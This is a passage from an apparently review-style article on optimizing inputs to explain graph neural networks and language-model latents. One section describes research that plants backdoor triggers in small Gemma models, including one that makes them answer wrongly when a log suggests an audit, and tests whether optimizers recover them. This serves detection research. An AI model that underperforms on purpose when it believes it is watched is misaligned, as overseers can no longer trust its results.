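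The experiment also explains why the graphs for the non-mutagenic class had no recognizable pattern. When nitro groups were absent, the classifier gave that class a probability of 0.984, so it predicts the class by default, without any particular evidence. Maximizing the score for such a class returns an arbitrary graph that lacks evidence for the mutagenic class. If XGNN's classifier had a similar default, the chlorine in its graphs could have been arbitrary too, though the two groups trained separate networks.

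A further test used artificial graphs, where the correct answer is known. A classifier trained to detect a pattern of five coloured nodes had 99.6% accuracy, but the graph that GNNInterpreter generated for this class didn't match the pattern. Wang and Shen used the generated graph to guess which looser rule the classifier was using, and built eight false patterns that fit the rule. They attached each false pattern to 5,000 graphs, and the classifier accepted between 55% and 88% of them, depending on the pattern. The optimized input had helped them correctly predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

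### Assembling molecules from fragments

Neither method reliably produces molecules. Yu and Gao (2024), in *MAGE*, tested this on Mutagenicity, another dataset of compounds with and without mutagenic effects, and compared both with their own method, which builds molecules from motifs. A motif is a fragment that recurs in the data, such as a ring. MAGE works as follows:

1. Cut the training molecules into fragments at certain bonds.
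2. Learn weights for the fragments of each molecule, so that their weighted average leads the classifier to the same prediction as the whole molecule.
3. Combine these weights with the class probabilities to score each fragment for each class, and keep those above a threshold.
4. Train an autoencoder to rebuild the molecules that the classifier assigns to the class, using the selected fragments and any single bonds left between them.
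5. Sample new molecules from it. Where the fragments fit together in several ways, choose the arrangement with the highest class probability.

The loss in step 4 is the sum of a reconstruction loss, which keeps the output close to the data, and a property loss, which rewards the target class. Validity comes from the fragments, which are already sound pieces of chemistry. These are the results on Mutagenicity, averaged over the two classes:

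| Method | Share of valid molecules | Mean class probability |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 29.5% | 0.941 |
| GNNInterpreter | 16% | 0.924 |
| MAGE | 100% | 0.996 |

Yu and Gao found that XGNN often made impossible rings and that GNNInterpreter's graphs tended to be disconnected. XGNN doesn't generate bond types, so Yu and Gao had to give its bonds a default type before checking validity, and its validity score depends partly on that choice. MAGE also produced only valid molecules on the five other datasets they tried.

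The mean probability can hide large differences between attempts. On a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, GNNInterpreter's mean for one class was 0.460 with a standard deviation of 0.498. Probabilities can only vary that much if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, so the method succeeded on a little under half of its attempts and failed on the rest.

### Learning to imitate real graphs

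Yue, Qu and Gan (2025), in *GIN-Graph*, train a generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated graphs from real ones. The generator minimizes

L_G + λL_c,

where L_G is low when the discriminator rates its graphs as real, and L_c is low when the classifier assigns them to the target class. Typicality therefore comes from a learned comparison with whole graphs, and not from a single average embedding. The generator uses the Gumbel-softmax to produce discrete edges and atoms.

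Yue and colleagues had noticed that a high class probability and a high similarity to the average embedding can both occur in useless graphs, such as those with far too many edges. They score each graph by

v = (s · p · d)^(1/3),

where s is the similarity, p the class probability and d a number that falls from 1 toward 0 as the ratio of edges to nodes moves away from the class average. On MUTAG, the mean v of the 100 best graphs was 0.876 for the mutagenic class and 0.751 for the other. GNNInterpreter's were 0.417 and 0.675.

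They call graphs with a low score v invalid, but v measures how typical a graph is, not whether it is chemically valid. In MUTAG's non-mutagenic class, the ratio of edges to nodes averages 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Decane, an ordinary molecule, is a chain of ten carbon atoms joined by nine bonds. Its ratio is 0.9, so its v is at most 0.016, and it counts as invalid only because it doesn't resemble the compounds in MUTAG.

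Neither GIN-Graph nor GNNInterpreter produced graphs showing that nitro groups and amino groups (NH₂) are both strong evidence of mutagenicity. GIN-Graph reproduced the carbon skeleton better. The researchers chose the example graphs for both methods by inspection, using prior knowledge of the datasets. Choosing examples this way is a problem for an explanation method because it favours graphs that show what people already expect the classifier to have learned.

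### Does the pattern come from the network or the data?

Yue and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from explaining its dataset, and note that the two look alike if the model has learned the data perfectly. The distinction matters most for MAGE and GIN-Graph, whose generators learn from real molecules. A generator trained on mutagens will produce nitro groups because mutagens contain them, even if the classifier doesn't respond to them.

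An experiment by Yu and Gao suggests how large this effect could be. With only the reconstruction loss, MAGE's mean class probabilities on Mutagenicity were 0.983 and 0.989. Adding the property loss raised them to 0.998 and 0.994, so imitating the molecules was almost enough on its own to reach these scores. The classifier still had some influence without the property loss, since it determined which molecules and fragments the generator learned from. But it had already assigned these molecules to the class, so close copies should score highly. Yu and Gao don't report the average probability of the real molecules, which would show whether MAGE's score any higher.

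A stronger test would train two classifiers on the same molecules but give one a deliberate flaw, for example by changing its training labels so that bromine indicates mutagenicity. A method that explains the classifier should generate molecules containing bromine for the flawed one but not for the other. If the generated molecules hardly differed between the two, they would summarize the dataset.

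Agreement with chemistry can't replace such a test. If a classifier has learned the wrong pattern, as in Wang and Shen's artificial graphs, a faithful explanation has to differ from the ground truth. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) evaluates predictive faithfulness and ground-truth faithfulness separately.

Because MAGE takes its building blocks from its training molecules, it can't show a response to a structure that never occurs in them, however strong the response is. A strong prior can prevent discoveries like the bonds between oxygen atoms that Therrien and colleagues found, just as a fluency penalty can hide a response to misspellings. Their method could find these bonds because its only hard constraint was valence. Someone looking for the network's mistakes therefore needs a weak prior, although a strong one is better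 for a chemist who wants to know what the network does with ordinary compounds.

### Changing a real molecule instead

A counterfactual molecule avoids part of this problem. It starts from a real molecule and changes it as little as possible while changing the prediction, as concept backpropagation does with chess positions. Numeroso and Bacciu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Graph Networks with Molecular Counterfactuals*, describe a method called MEG. For a molecule m in class c, it looks for a molecule m′ that maximizes

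−αp_c(m′) + (1 − α)K(m′, m).

Here p_c is the probability of the original class, K measures the similarity of the two molecules, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. K can be computed from either chemical fingerprints, which list the small substructures around each atom, or the network's embeddings. Like XGNN, MEG uses reinforcement learning, but it only allows edits that keep the molecule chemically valid.

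One of their networks predicted how well compounds dissolve in water. For the pesticide pentachlorophenol, it predicted a log solubility of −4.01, close to the true value of −4.28. After MEG removed the oxygen atom, the prediction fell to −5.93, or roughly 80 times less soluble. The change in prediction must come from the edit because the two molecules differ so little, whereas a molecule generated from scratch would have no original to compare it with.

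Another network classified compounds as toxic or non-toxic with 87% accuracy. Adding one carbon atom to a non-toxic compound changed the prediction from 70% non-toxic to 90% toxic. Adding one to a different compound changed the prediction from 78% toxic to 94% non-toxic. Numeroso and Bacciu describe the second case as potentially dangerous, because it suggests that trivial changes can make the network classify a toxic compound as non-toxic. Nobody tested the new compounds in a laboratory, so the predictions for them could be right.

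Each result also concerns a single molecule. *MPGE* (2026) points out that a counterfactual shows the model's sensitivity to one edit, but not which other changes would leave its prediction unchanged. Removing the oxygen from pentachlorophenol lowers its predicted solubility, but we can't tell from this whether replacing the oxygen with sulphur would have the same effect, or whether oxygen matters as much in other compounds.

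Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, use a diffusion model to keep the edits realistic. The model turns a random graph into a plausible molecule in many small steps, drawing atoms and bonds at random along the way. Their method works out which random numbers would have produced the original molecule, then repeats the process with the same numbers while steering the result toward the other class. Most draws come out as before, so most of the molecule stays the same. Unlike many earlier methods, theirs can change a bond's type as well as add and remove bonds. It did better than the earlier methods on four datasets, two of them molecular.

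Bechtoldt and Bender also check each counterfactual on a second network, trained separately to imitate the first. Suppose a method tries to change the prediction for 100 molecules and succeeds with 80, and the second network's prediction also changes for 60 of those 80. The "non-adversarial rate" is then 60/80, or 75%, and the rate over all 100 molecules is 60%. They treat the 20 counterfactuals that change only the first network's prediction as unfaithful, because these depend on quirks of that network's weights.

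Whether that judgment is right depends on the purpose. If the goal is to learn which chemical patterns a network can pick up from the data, a quirk of one network is noise. But a counterfactual that works only on this network still describes its behaviour correctly, and someone who plans to rely on the network needs to know about its quirks. The check is better understood as a way to separate counterfactuals that also work on other networks from those that work only on this one.

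### DNA and proteins

As with text, any sequence of DNA bases or amino acids is valid, but hardly any do anything useful. A protein of 90 amino acids has 20⁹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹¹⁷. In *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024), most of the methods compared failed to find a sequence that scored higher than the best one in the starting data, both for proteins of this length and for a fluorescent protein of 238 amino acids.

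*Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* combined its relaxation with a generative prior. In the joint version, a trained generator produces the sequence and a predictor scores it. *A primer on model-guided exploration of fitness landscapes for biological sequence design* (2020) cites another differentiable method, which Johannes Linder and Georg Seelig developed for both DNA and proteins.

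More recent work trains the generator itself to produce high-scoring sequences. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025) trains a diffusion model this way to generate 200-base DNA sequences that switch on genes in a particular type of cell. The data consist of about 700,000 sequences whose activity researchers had measured in the laboratory. One network scores sequences during training and another evaluates the results, so exploiting errors that only the first network makes does not improve the evaluation.

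This work aims at design, and a designer can discard a sequence that scores well on only one network. For interpretability, such a sequence is worth keeping because it may expose an error like the one with the oxygen bonds. A laboratory measurement can then show which network was wrong.

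## Are optimized texts faithful explanations of language-model concepts?

A chemist can measure a molecule when two networks disagree about it, and a program can check whether a chess queen is really under attack. Most features of a language model have no outside check like this. A latent has no definition apart from what it responds to and what it does in the model, so an explanation is faithful only if it matches that behaviour. An optimized text can match part of it and miss the rest, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

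- Activation: does the text activate the feature strongly?
- Coverage: does it show everything the feature responds to?
- Prediction: does it help someone predict how the feature responds to ordinary text?
- Use: does the model use the feature in the way the text suggests?

Suppose a latent has an activation of 50 on the word "magnet", 20 on "compass" and 5 on most texts about physics. An optimizer might return "magnet magnet", which has a high activation but leaves out compasses and the rest of physics. Anyone relying on this text would expect no activation on most of the texts where the latent is active. The text also doesn't show whether the latent makes the model write about magnetism or merely makes a technical style more likely.

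Running the network on a text is enough to measure activation, but assessing coverage, prediction and use requires other kinds of evidence. The comparisons between GCG, BEAST, EPO and ADAPT were all about activation. The 3% figure from Baeumel and colleagues is too, but for vectors that BERT never receives when it reads text.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one feature in particular detail, the neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example" and similar phrases. These are some of the prompts from their 60 runs of EPO:

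| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
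| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 |

Another prompt ended in the Spanish word "ejemplo" and reached 7.64. This prompt and the misspellings suggest that the neuron detects the introduction of an example in more than one spelling and language. A description based on the top dataset examples would probably have left out the misspellings, so optimization improved coverage here.

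The combined phrases are harder to interpret. EPO also found "for eg" and "example f.ie.", and Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases, so including more of them raises its activation. The prompts in the table are not enough to test this. The two with the highest activations end in a plain "example," and "so for example", while "ie example, if" reaches only 6.71. The words before the phrase also vary, which may explain the differences in activation. A proper test would put different endings after the same opening words.

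The activation EPO reached depended heavily on the random start, and the least successful run reached only 2.4. Almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but many other kinds of prompt also activated the neuron at levels below 5. A researcher who ran EPO only once and reached 2.4 could therefore have ended up with an unrelated text and a wrong explanation, with no sign in the results that anything was missing.

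Even all 60 runs together explain only the neuron's strong responses. If most of its activations on ordinary text are below 5, "phrases that introduce an example" is a poor guide to when the neuron is active. Thompson and colleagues warn that the most activating prompts may not be representative of how a feature usually works. For a neuron in layer 3, even the strongest prompts had no common theme. That neuron seemed to respond to words like "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:", and to "depending".

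Two suggested ways to find more varied prompts are to look for ones that activate a feature less than maximally and ones that activate it through different internal computations. Repeating a search from new starting points also gives some variety, because the search gets stuck at different local optima.

### Misleading labels and shortcuts

Optimized texts can also expose mistakes in existing explanations. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes data on the latents of many models, including automatically generated descriptions. Graham and colleagues found that one latent with a misleading description mostly responds to the number "1". Given the description and the top dataset examples, GPT-4o wrote texts that missed the pattern, while EPO and its extensions found specific texts that activated the latent strongly. The dataset examples for another latent suggested that it responds mainly to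 recent celebrities, but the optimizers reached higher activations with famous people from the past.

These cases show that optimization can improve coverage, but Graham and colleagues present them as individual examples, so we don't know how many labels are wrong. The description of the first latent would lead someone to expect activity on the wrong texts, whereas "recent celebrities" is only too narrow. In both cases the optimized text suggests a correction that is easy to check. One can measure the first latent's activation on ordinary sentences that contain "1", and the second's on ordinary sentences that mention historical figures.

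Other optimized texts reach their target by a shortcut. In the healthcare story, for example, the sentence about "shingles" and "fever" steered a model towards "rash" in the medical sense. The score depended only on the probability of "rash", which is the same token in both senses, so it did not favor the intended one. In their sample of 20 stories, Graham and colleagues found one such double meaning in EPO's results and two in GCG's, far fewer than the cases in which the optimizer inserted the target word.

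Whether a shortcut is a failure depends on the question. The sentence correctly shows one way to raise the probability of "rash", but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what makes the model judge a plan reckless. Graham and colleagues similarly argue that if a latent responds strongly to a word's form whatever its meaning, a shortcut reveals a real property of the latent. They inspected shortcuts manually to separate informative ones from artifacts. For the healthcare story, one could also check which other predictions rise along with "rash". If "itchy" becomes more likely but "reckless" doesn't, the model is predicting the word in its medical sense.

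### Searching for planted triggers

For most features, nobody knows the complete correct explanation, so Graham and colleagues also tested the optimizers on behavior whose cause they had planted. They trained small Gemma models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. For some models the trigger was a password of one to three tokens, and for another it was any log entry suggesting that someone was auditing the model. The optimizers searched for texts that maximized the probability of wrong answers, and the researchers checked whether those texts contained the trigger.

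EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered a longer one. A two-token password has no effect until both tokens are in place, so a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal from finding only one of them.

The texts still made the models give more wrong answers, though fewer than the real passwords did. Some worked by adding a second question or by asking for something else, such as the letters of an alphabet. One began with a phrase about Japanese women and had no obvious connection to the question or the password. An optimized text can therefore produce the behaviour without revealing the cause the researchers planted.

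The optimizers also failed to find the audit trigger. Graham and colleagues showed GPT-4o three real triggers and one optimized text, and it picked the optimized text as the odd one out every time. They suspected that the probability of a wrong answer was too indirect a target, so they trained a probe to detect the audit trigger from the model's activations. They then had EPO maximize activation along the probe's direction. The new texts were much closer to the real trigger, and the model gave deliberately wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

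So the search works much better when an internal feature represents the trigger and the researcher knows which feature it is. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, and someone searching for an unknown trigger wouldn't have any. A sparse autoencoder can find latents without such examples. If one of them represented the trigger, optimizing text to activate it might work as well as using the probe did, but the researcher would first have to pick it out from thousands of others.

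### What the raters judged

The rater study by Cardoso and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether people can see a pattern in optimized texts. It covered 60 latents, 50 from their set of mostly difficult latents and 10 added ones with an activation ratio above 1. For each latent, three raters, one of whom was also an author, assessed three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT.

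Raters scored each prompt from 1 to 5. A prompt got 1 if it had no discernible pattern, 2 if it was in roughly the right subject area, and 3 if its pattern made sense only to someone who already knew the explanation. It got 4 if the pattern was clear but differed from the dataset examples, for instance by being in another language, and 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched them. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

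For GCG, activation and rating correlated at 0.645. Prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were overwhelmingly interpretable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's, and the fluency penalty made no significant difference. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that maximizing activation finds meaningful patterns and doesn't just exploit artifacts.

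The correlation is good evidence that the strongest prompts are not usually meaningless, but it leaves more than half of the variation in ratings unexplained, since 0.645² is about 0.42. Adding ten latents with high activation ratios may also have raised the correlation, because a wider range of activations tends to make a correlation stronger.

A more serious limitation is that the raters saw the prompts together with an explanation of the latent and its top dataset examples. The researchers had written these explanations because some latents are hard to understand from the examples alone. The ratings therefore measure how well a prompt matches an explanation the raters already had, whereas someone studying a new latent has to work out the explanation.

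The scale also gives no credit for improving on the dataset examples. A prompt with "ejemplo" would get at most a 4 for the "example" neuron, although it shows something that English examples don't. If the explanation were wrong, a prompt that revealed the true pattern might get a 1.

The same caution applies to the fluency-penalty result. A rater who knows that a latent is about magnets can find "magnetism" in a string of nonsense, but someone without that knowledge might benefit more from a readable sentence. A stricter study would show people only the optimized texts, ask them to describe the latent, and test their descriptions on new text.

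### Prediction tests with images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind on image networks. Participants studied optimized images or real photographs that strongly activated a feature, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time after studying optimized images and 92% after studying real photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident after studying real photographs.

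Optimized images therefore help with prediction, but dataset examples helped more in this study. One reason may be that the test images were also photographs, so the dataset examples resembled them more closely. The test is still fair, because most people want an explanation to help them predict responses to ordinary inputs. The advantage of dataset examples might be larger for text, where optimized inputs are often gibberish. On the other hand, a text's key word can be easier to identify than the key part of a photograph. Finding out whether the advantage is larger for text would require a similar study with language models.

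In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that an optimized image can be entirely misleading. They built circuits into a network that made a feature's optimized image show an arbitrary pattern without changing the feature's behaviour on photographs. This is possible if the network can distinguish photographs from optimized images, because it can then compute a different function on each. They also found that unmanipulated networks process the two kinds of image very differently.

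Language models contain the information that such a circuit would need. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a summary of research at George Washington University, describes a simple classifier that uses only a few of a model's activations to separate optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. A feature may therefore behave differently on optimized text than on natural text, so researchers have to test the two separately, though this doesn't mean that ordinary language models contain misleading circuits.

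### The illusion in dataset examples

Dataset examples can also mislead, even though they are real text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual BERT neurons in several datasets. The top sentences within one dataset often had an obvious theme, but for neuron 221 each dataset had a different one. Annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. The same effect appeared for random directions in activation space, which there is no particular reason to expect the network to use.

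The annotators imagined some of the apparent patterns, since they reported patterns even in 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute such patterns to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrowness of common datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the English language. If a neuron responds to a complicated combination of properties, the closest matches in an encyclopedia may all be about battles, and those in a collection of questions may all be about phones.

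This is a failure of coverage, and it also harms prediction when someone applies the explanation to a different kind of text. An optimizer isn't limited to one dataset, but a single run can give the same false impression of a simple theme, because it also returns a few similar texts from a small part of the possible inputs. Comparing results across several datasets and several independent runs addresses both problems. Sparse latents should be less prone to the illusion than neurons, because they are designed to separate overlapping features. It can still occur, as with the latent whose examples show "the" but not its responses to "nel" and "nella".

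### Scoring explanations by their predictions

Testing predictions with human participants is slow, so researchers working on language models usually have another language model make the predictions. In simulation, the model reads some text and a description of a latent, then predicts the latent's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

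Tests that need less compute have the model give a yes-or-no answer. In detection, the model judges whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between these tests and simulation, so they measure something similar but aren't interchangeable.

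According to the same paper, explanations written from the top examples alone tend to be too narrow because they leave out weaker activations, while explanations written from examples spread evenly over all activation levels tend to be too broad. Optimized texts are more extreme than the top dataset examples, so explanations based only on them may be narrower still.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines how the structure of test data can let a scorer do well without using the explanation. A useful control is to swap the explanations of different latents. When the explanations of 50 latents were shuffled, one scorer's detection score fell from 0.803 to 0.504, close to guessing, so the scorer did depend on the explanation in that test.

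Another test used passages made by joining four short snippets, some of which activated the latent. The scorer reached 0.476 on these passages but scored 0.146 lower on natural ones, and it did worse on natural text for 43 of the 49 latents. Test data that is easier than natural text thus makes explanations look more predictive than they are. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to how researchers set up the whole procedure.

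Despite these weaknesses, prediction scores would be a good way to compare optimized texts with dataset examples. A language model could describe each latent three times, once from the dataset examples, once from the optimized texts and once from both. One could then score the descriptions on natural passages the model hasn't seen, with shuffled descriptions as the control. If the optimized texts add useful information, the descriptions based on both should score highest. Cardoso and colleagues mention automated scoring as future work, and Graham and colleagues suggest that optimized texts could lead to more precise automatic descriptions.

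Paulo and Belrose propose evaluating latents without a written description, since a poor description can hide a clear pattern. In one of their methods, intruder detection, a judge looks for the text that doesn't belong among several that activate the latent. A judge could test optimized texts in the same way, much as GPT-4o did with the audit triggers. But if the judge can always pick out the optimized text from natural examples, its broken grammar could be the reason, so the test would also need equally broken text that doesn't activate the latent.

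### Interference and small edits

A text can also activate an unrelated latent. The directions of latents overlap, so activity along one can add to the activation of others. Suppose latents A and B have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.2. A text that produces a strength of 50 along B's direction adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 to the dot product with A's direction. If the autoencoder sets A to zero only below a cutoff of 4, that 10 alone is enough to activate A.

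Cardoso and colleagues point out that such interference is a particular risk for prompts with low activations. If A reaches 60 on text that matches it, an optimizer that gets stuck at 10 may return a text about B's subject. This may be one reason activation and interpretability were less closely related at low activations. A similar effect could explain the mixed causes that Thompson and colleagues found below 5. A high activation ratio makes interference a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because several other latents can contribute at once.

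Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much changing a single token can alter a sparse autoencoder's latents. They adapted GCG to replace one token of a text or add one at the end. In some tests they tried to turn a particular latent on or off. In others they tried to make the set of active latents as different as possible from the original set, or as similar as possible to that of an unrelated text. They measured similarity as the share of the k most active latents that two texts have in common.

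Li and colleagues used latents from Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters and from Llama 3 8B. The texts included film reviews and short news items, such as pairs of business and sports stories. Changing one token strongly affected the latents in most tests, and in one example a single replacement doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. They conclude that the concepts assigned to latents are fragile.

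The argument assumes that a small edit changes a text's meaning only slightly, which isn't always true. Some of the news items were only five tokens long, and replacing "profits" with "goals" in such a text could turn business news into sport. But the language model's own activations changed little, and they would probably have changed more if the edits had greatly changed the meaning. The weakness therefore seems to be mainly in the autoencoder that computes the latents.

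Optimized texts can be misleading explanations because GCG and its descendants search for the kind of token that can activate a latent in unrelated text, and a high activation doesn't distinguish such a token from one that expresses the concept. One can test a suspicious token by inserting it into many ordinary sentences. If it activates the latent in all of them, the latent responds to the token itself. If it activates the latent in only a few contexts, while natural expressions of the concept do so in most, the optimization has probably exploited a quirk.

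### Controls with random networks

Cardoso and colleagues also support optimized texts with an argument they call causal grounding. Citing *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), they say that methods based on correlations can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An optimized text, in contrast, causes the activation, so accidental associations in a dataset can't mislead the researcher.

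The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis seemed to find brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues show something similar with a randomly initialized BERT. Using 300 film reviews, they trained a probe on its activations, and the probe could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. The random network had no concept of sentiment, but its activations still carried information about the words in each review.

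However, Méloux and colleagues include causal methods among those that can produce plausible explanations for random networks. Showing that a text causes an activation rules out a coincidence in the dataset, but it doesn't show that the network has learned the concept a reader finds in the text.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies of those models with randomized weights. They had a language model explain 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Scores fell to near chance only when each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

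In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in the random models, latents in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "magnet" in it.

An optimizer applied to such a latent would probably return a text containing "magnet", and a rater would probably find it easy to interpret. The explanation "responds to the token 'magnet'" would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the network has a concept of magnetism. Evidence for that concept should include responses to texts about magnets that don't contain the word, and to the same idea in other languages.

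A random control would show how much of ADAPT's success depends on learned concepts. One could train autoencoders on randomized copies of Gemma 2 2B and run ADAPT on their latents. Raters would then judge the resulting prompts mixed with those from the trained model. Méloux and colleagues recommend such comparisons and note that a few random versions are enough for a basic statistical test. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If prompts from the randomized models got equally good ratings, readability alone would be weak evidence of a learned concept. The comparison would be most informative for latents in late layers, where trained and random networks differ most.

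### Does the model use the feature that way?

An optimized text may activate a feature through a different internal route than ordinary text does. The unintelligible prompts of Melamed and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Many of them have the same effect on models other than the one used to find them, so they depend on something the models share and not only on quirks of one set of weights. Researchers can't directly test a latent's optimized texts on other models in this way, because each latent belongs to one model.

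Later work summarized by GWU compared how models process natural and optimized prompts internally. In models trained to follow instructions, the internal predictions for a natural prompt and its unintelligible optimized counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and became similar again near the end. The optimized prompts consisted mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in training data. Switching off the activations that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt did not consistently affect optimized prompts more than natural ones, so the researchers found no separate mechanism for handling optimized text.

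Different activations in the middle layers can thus produce the same output. If someone optimizes a text for a latent in a late layer, the model may compute that latent from different earlier features than it would with natural text. The optimized text is then weak evidence of how the model normally computes the latent, even if its key words fit the latent's usual meaning.

Shuffling the tokens is a simple way to test whether their order matters. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites evidence that optimized prompts can be more robust to shuffling than natural prompts, less robust or equally robust, depending on the model family. If a latent still activates after the tokens are shuffled, the sentence they seem to form is a poor basis for an explanation.

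None of these tests measures what the latent does once it is active. *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores an explanation separately on inputs and outputs. For the input score, a language model reads the explanation and writes five texts that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the researchers compare the activations. For the output score, they strengthen the latent while the model being studied writes, and check whether the resulting text fits the explanation better than text written when random other latents are strengthened.

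The two scores can disagree without either being wrong. Some latents are active just before the model produces a certain word. A text that activates a latent for predicting "dog" might mention a canine or an animal that startles people, without containing "dog". Someone who read only the text would describe the latent as an animal detector, but strengthening it would make the model write "dog". Cardoso and colleagues allowed for such latents by showing raters the model's three most likely next words after each prompt.

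Strengthening a latent shows what effects it can have, which may differ from its effect in a particular text. To test its effect there, one can remove the latent's contribution while the model reads the text and check whether the output changes, as Lin and colleagues did with features of the chess network. This test would suit the audit experiment, where the texts that maximized the probe's direction made the model answer wrongly but also changed many other activations. If removing only that direction restored the correct answers, the model would have been using it to determine when to answer wrongly. If the wrong answers continued, the probe might only have detected the trigger while the model relied on something else.
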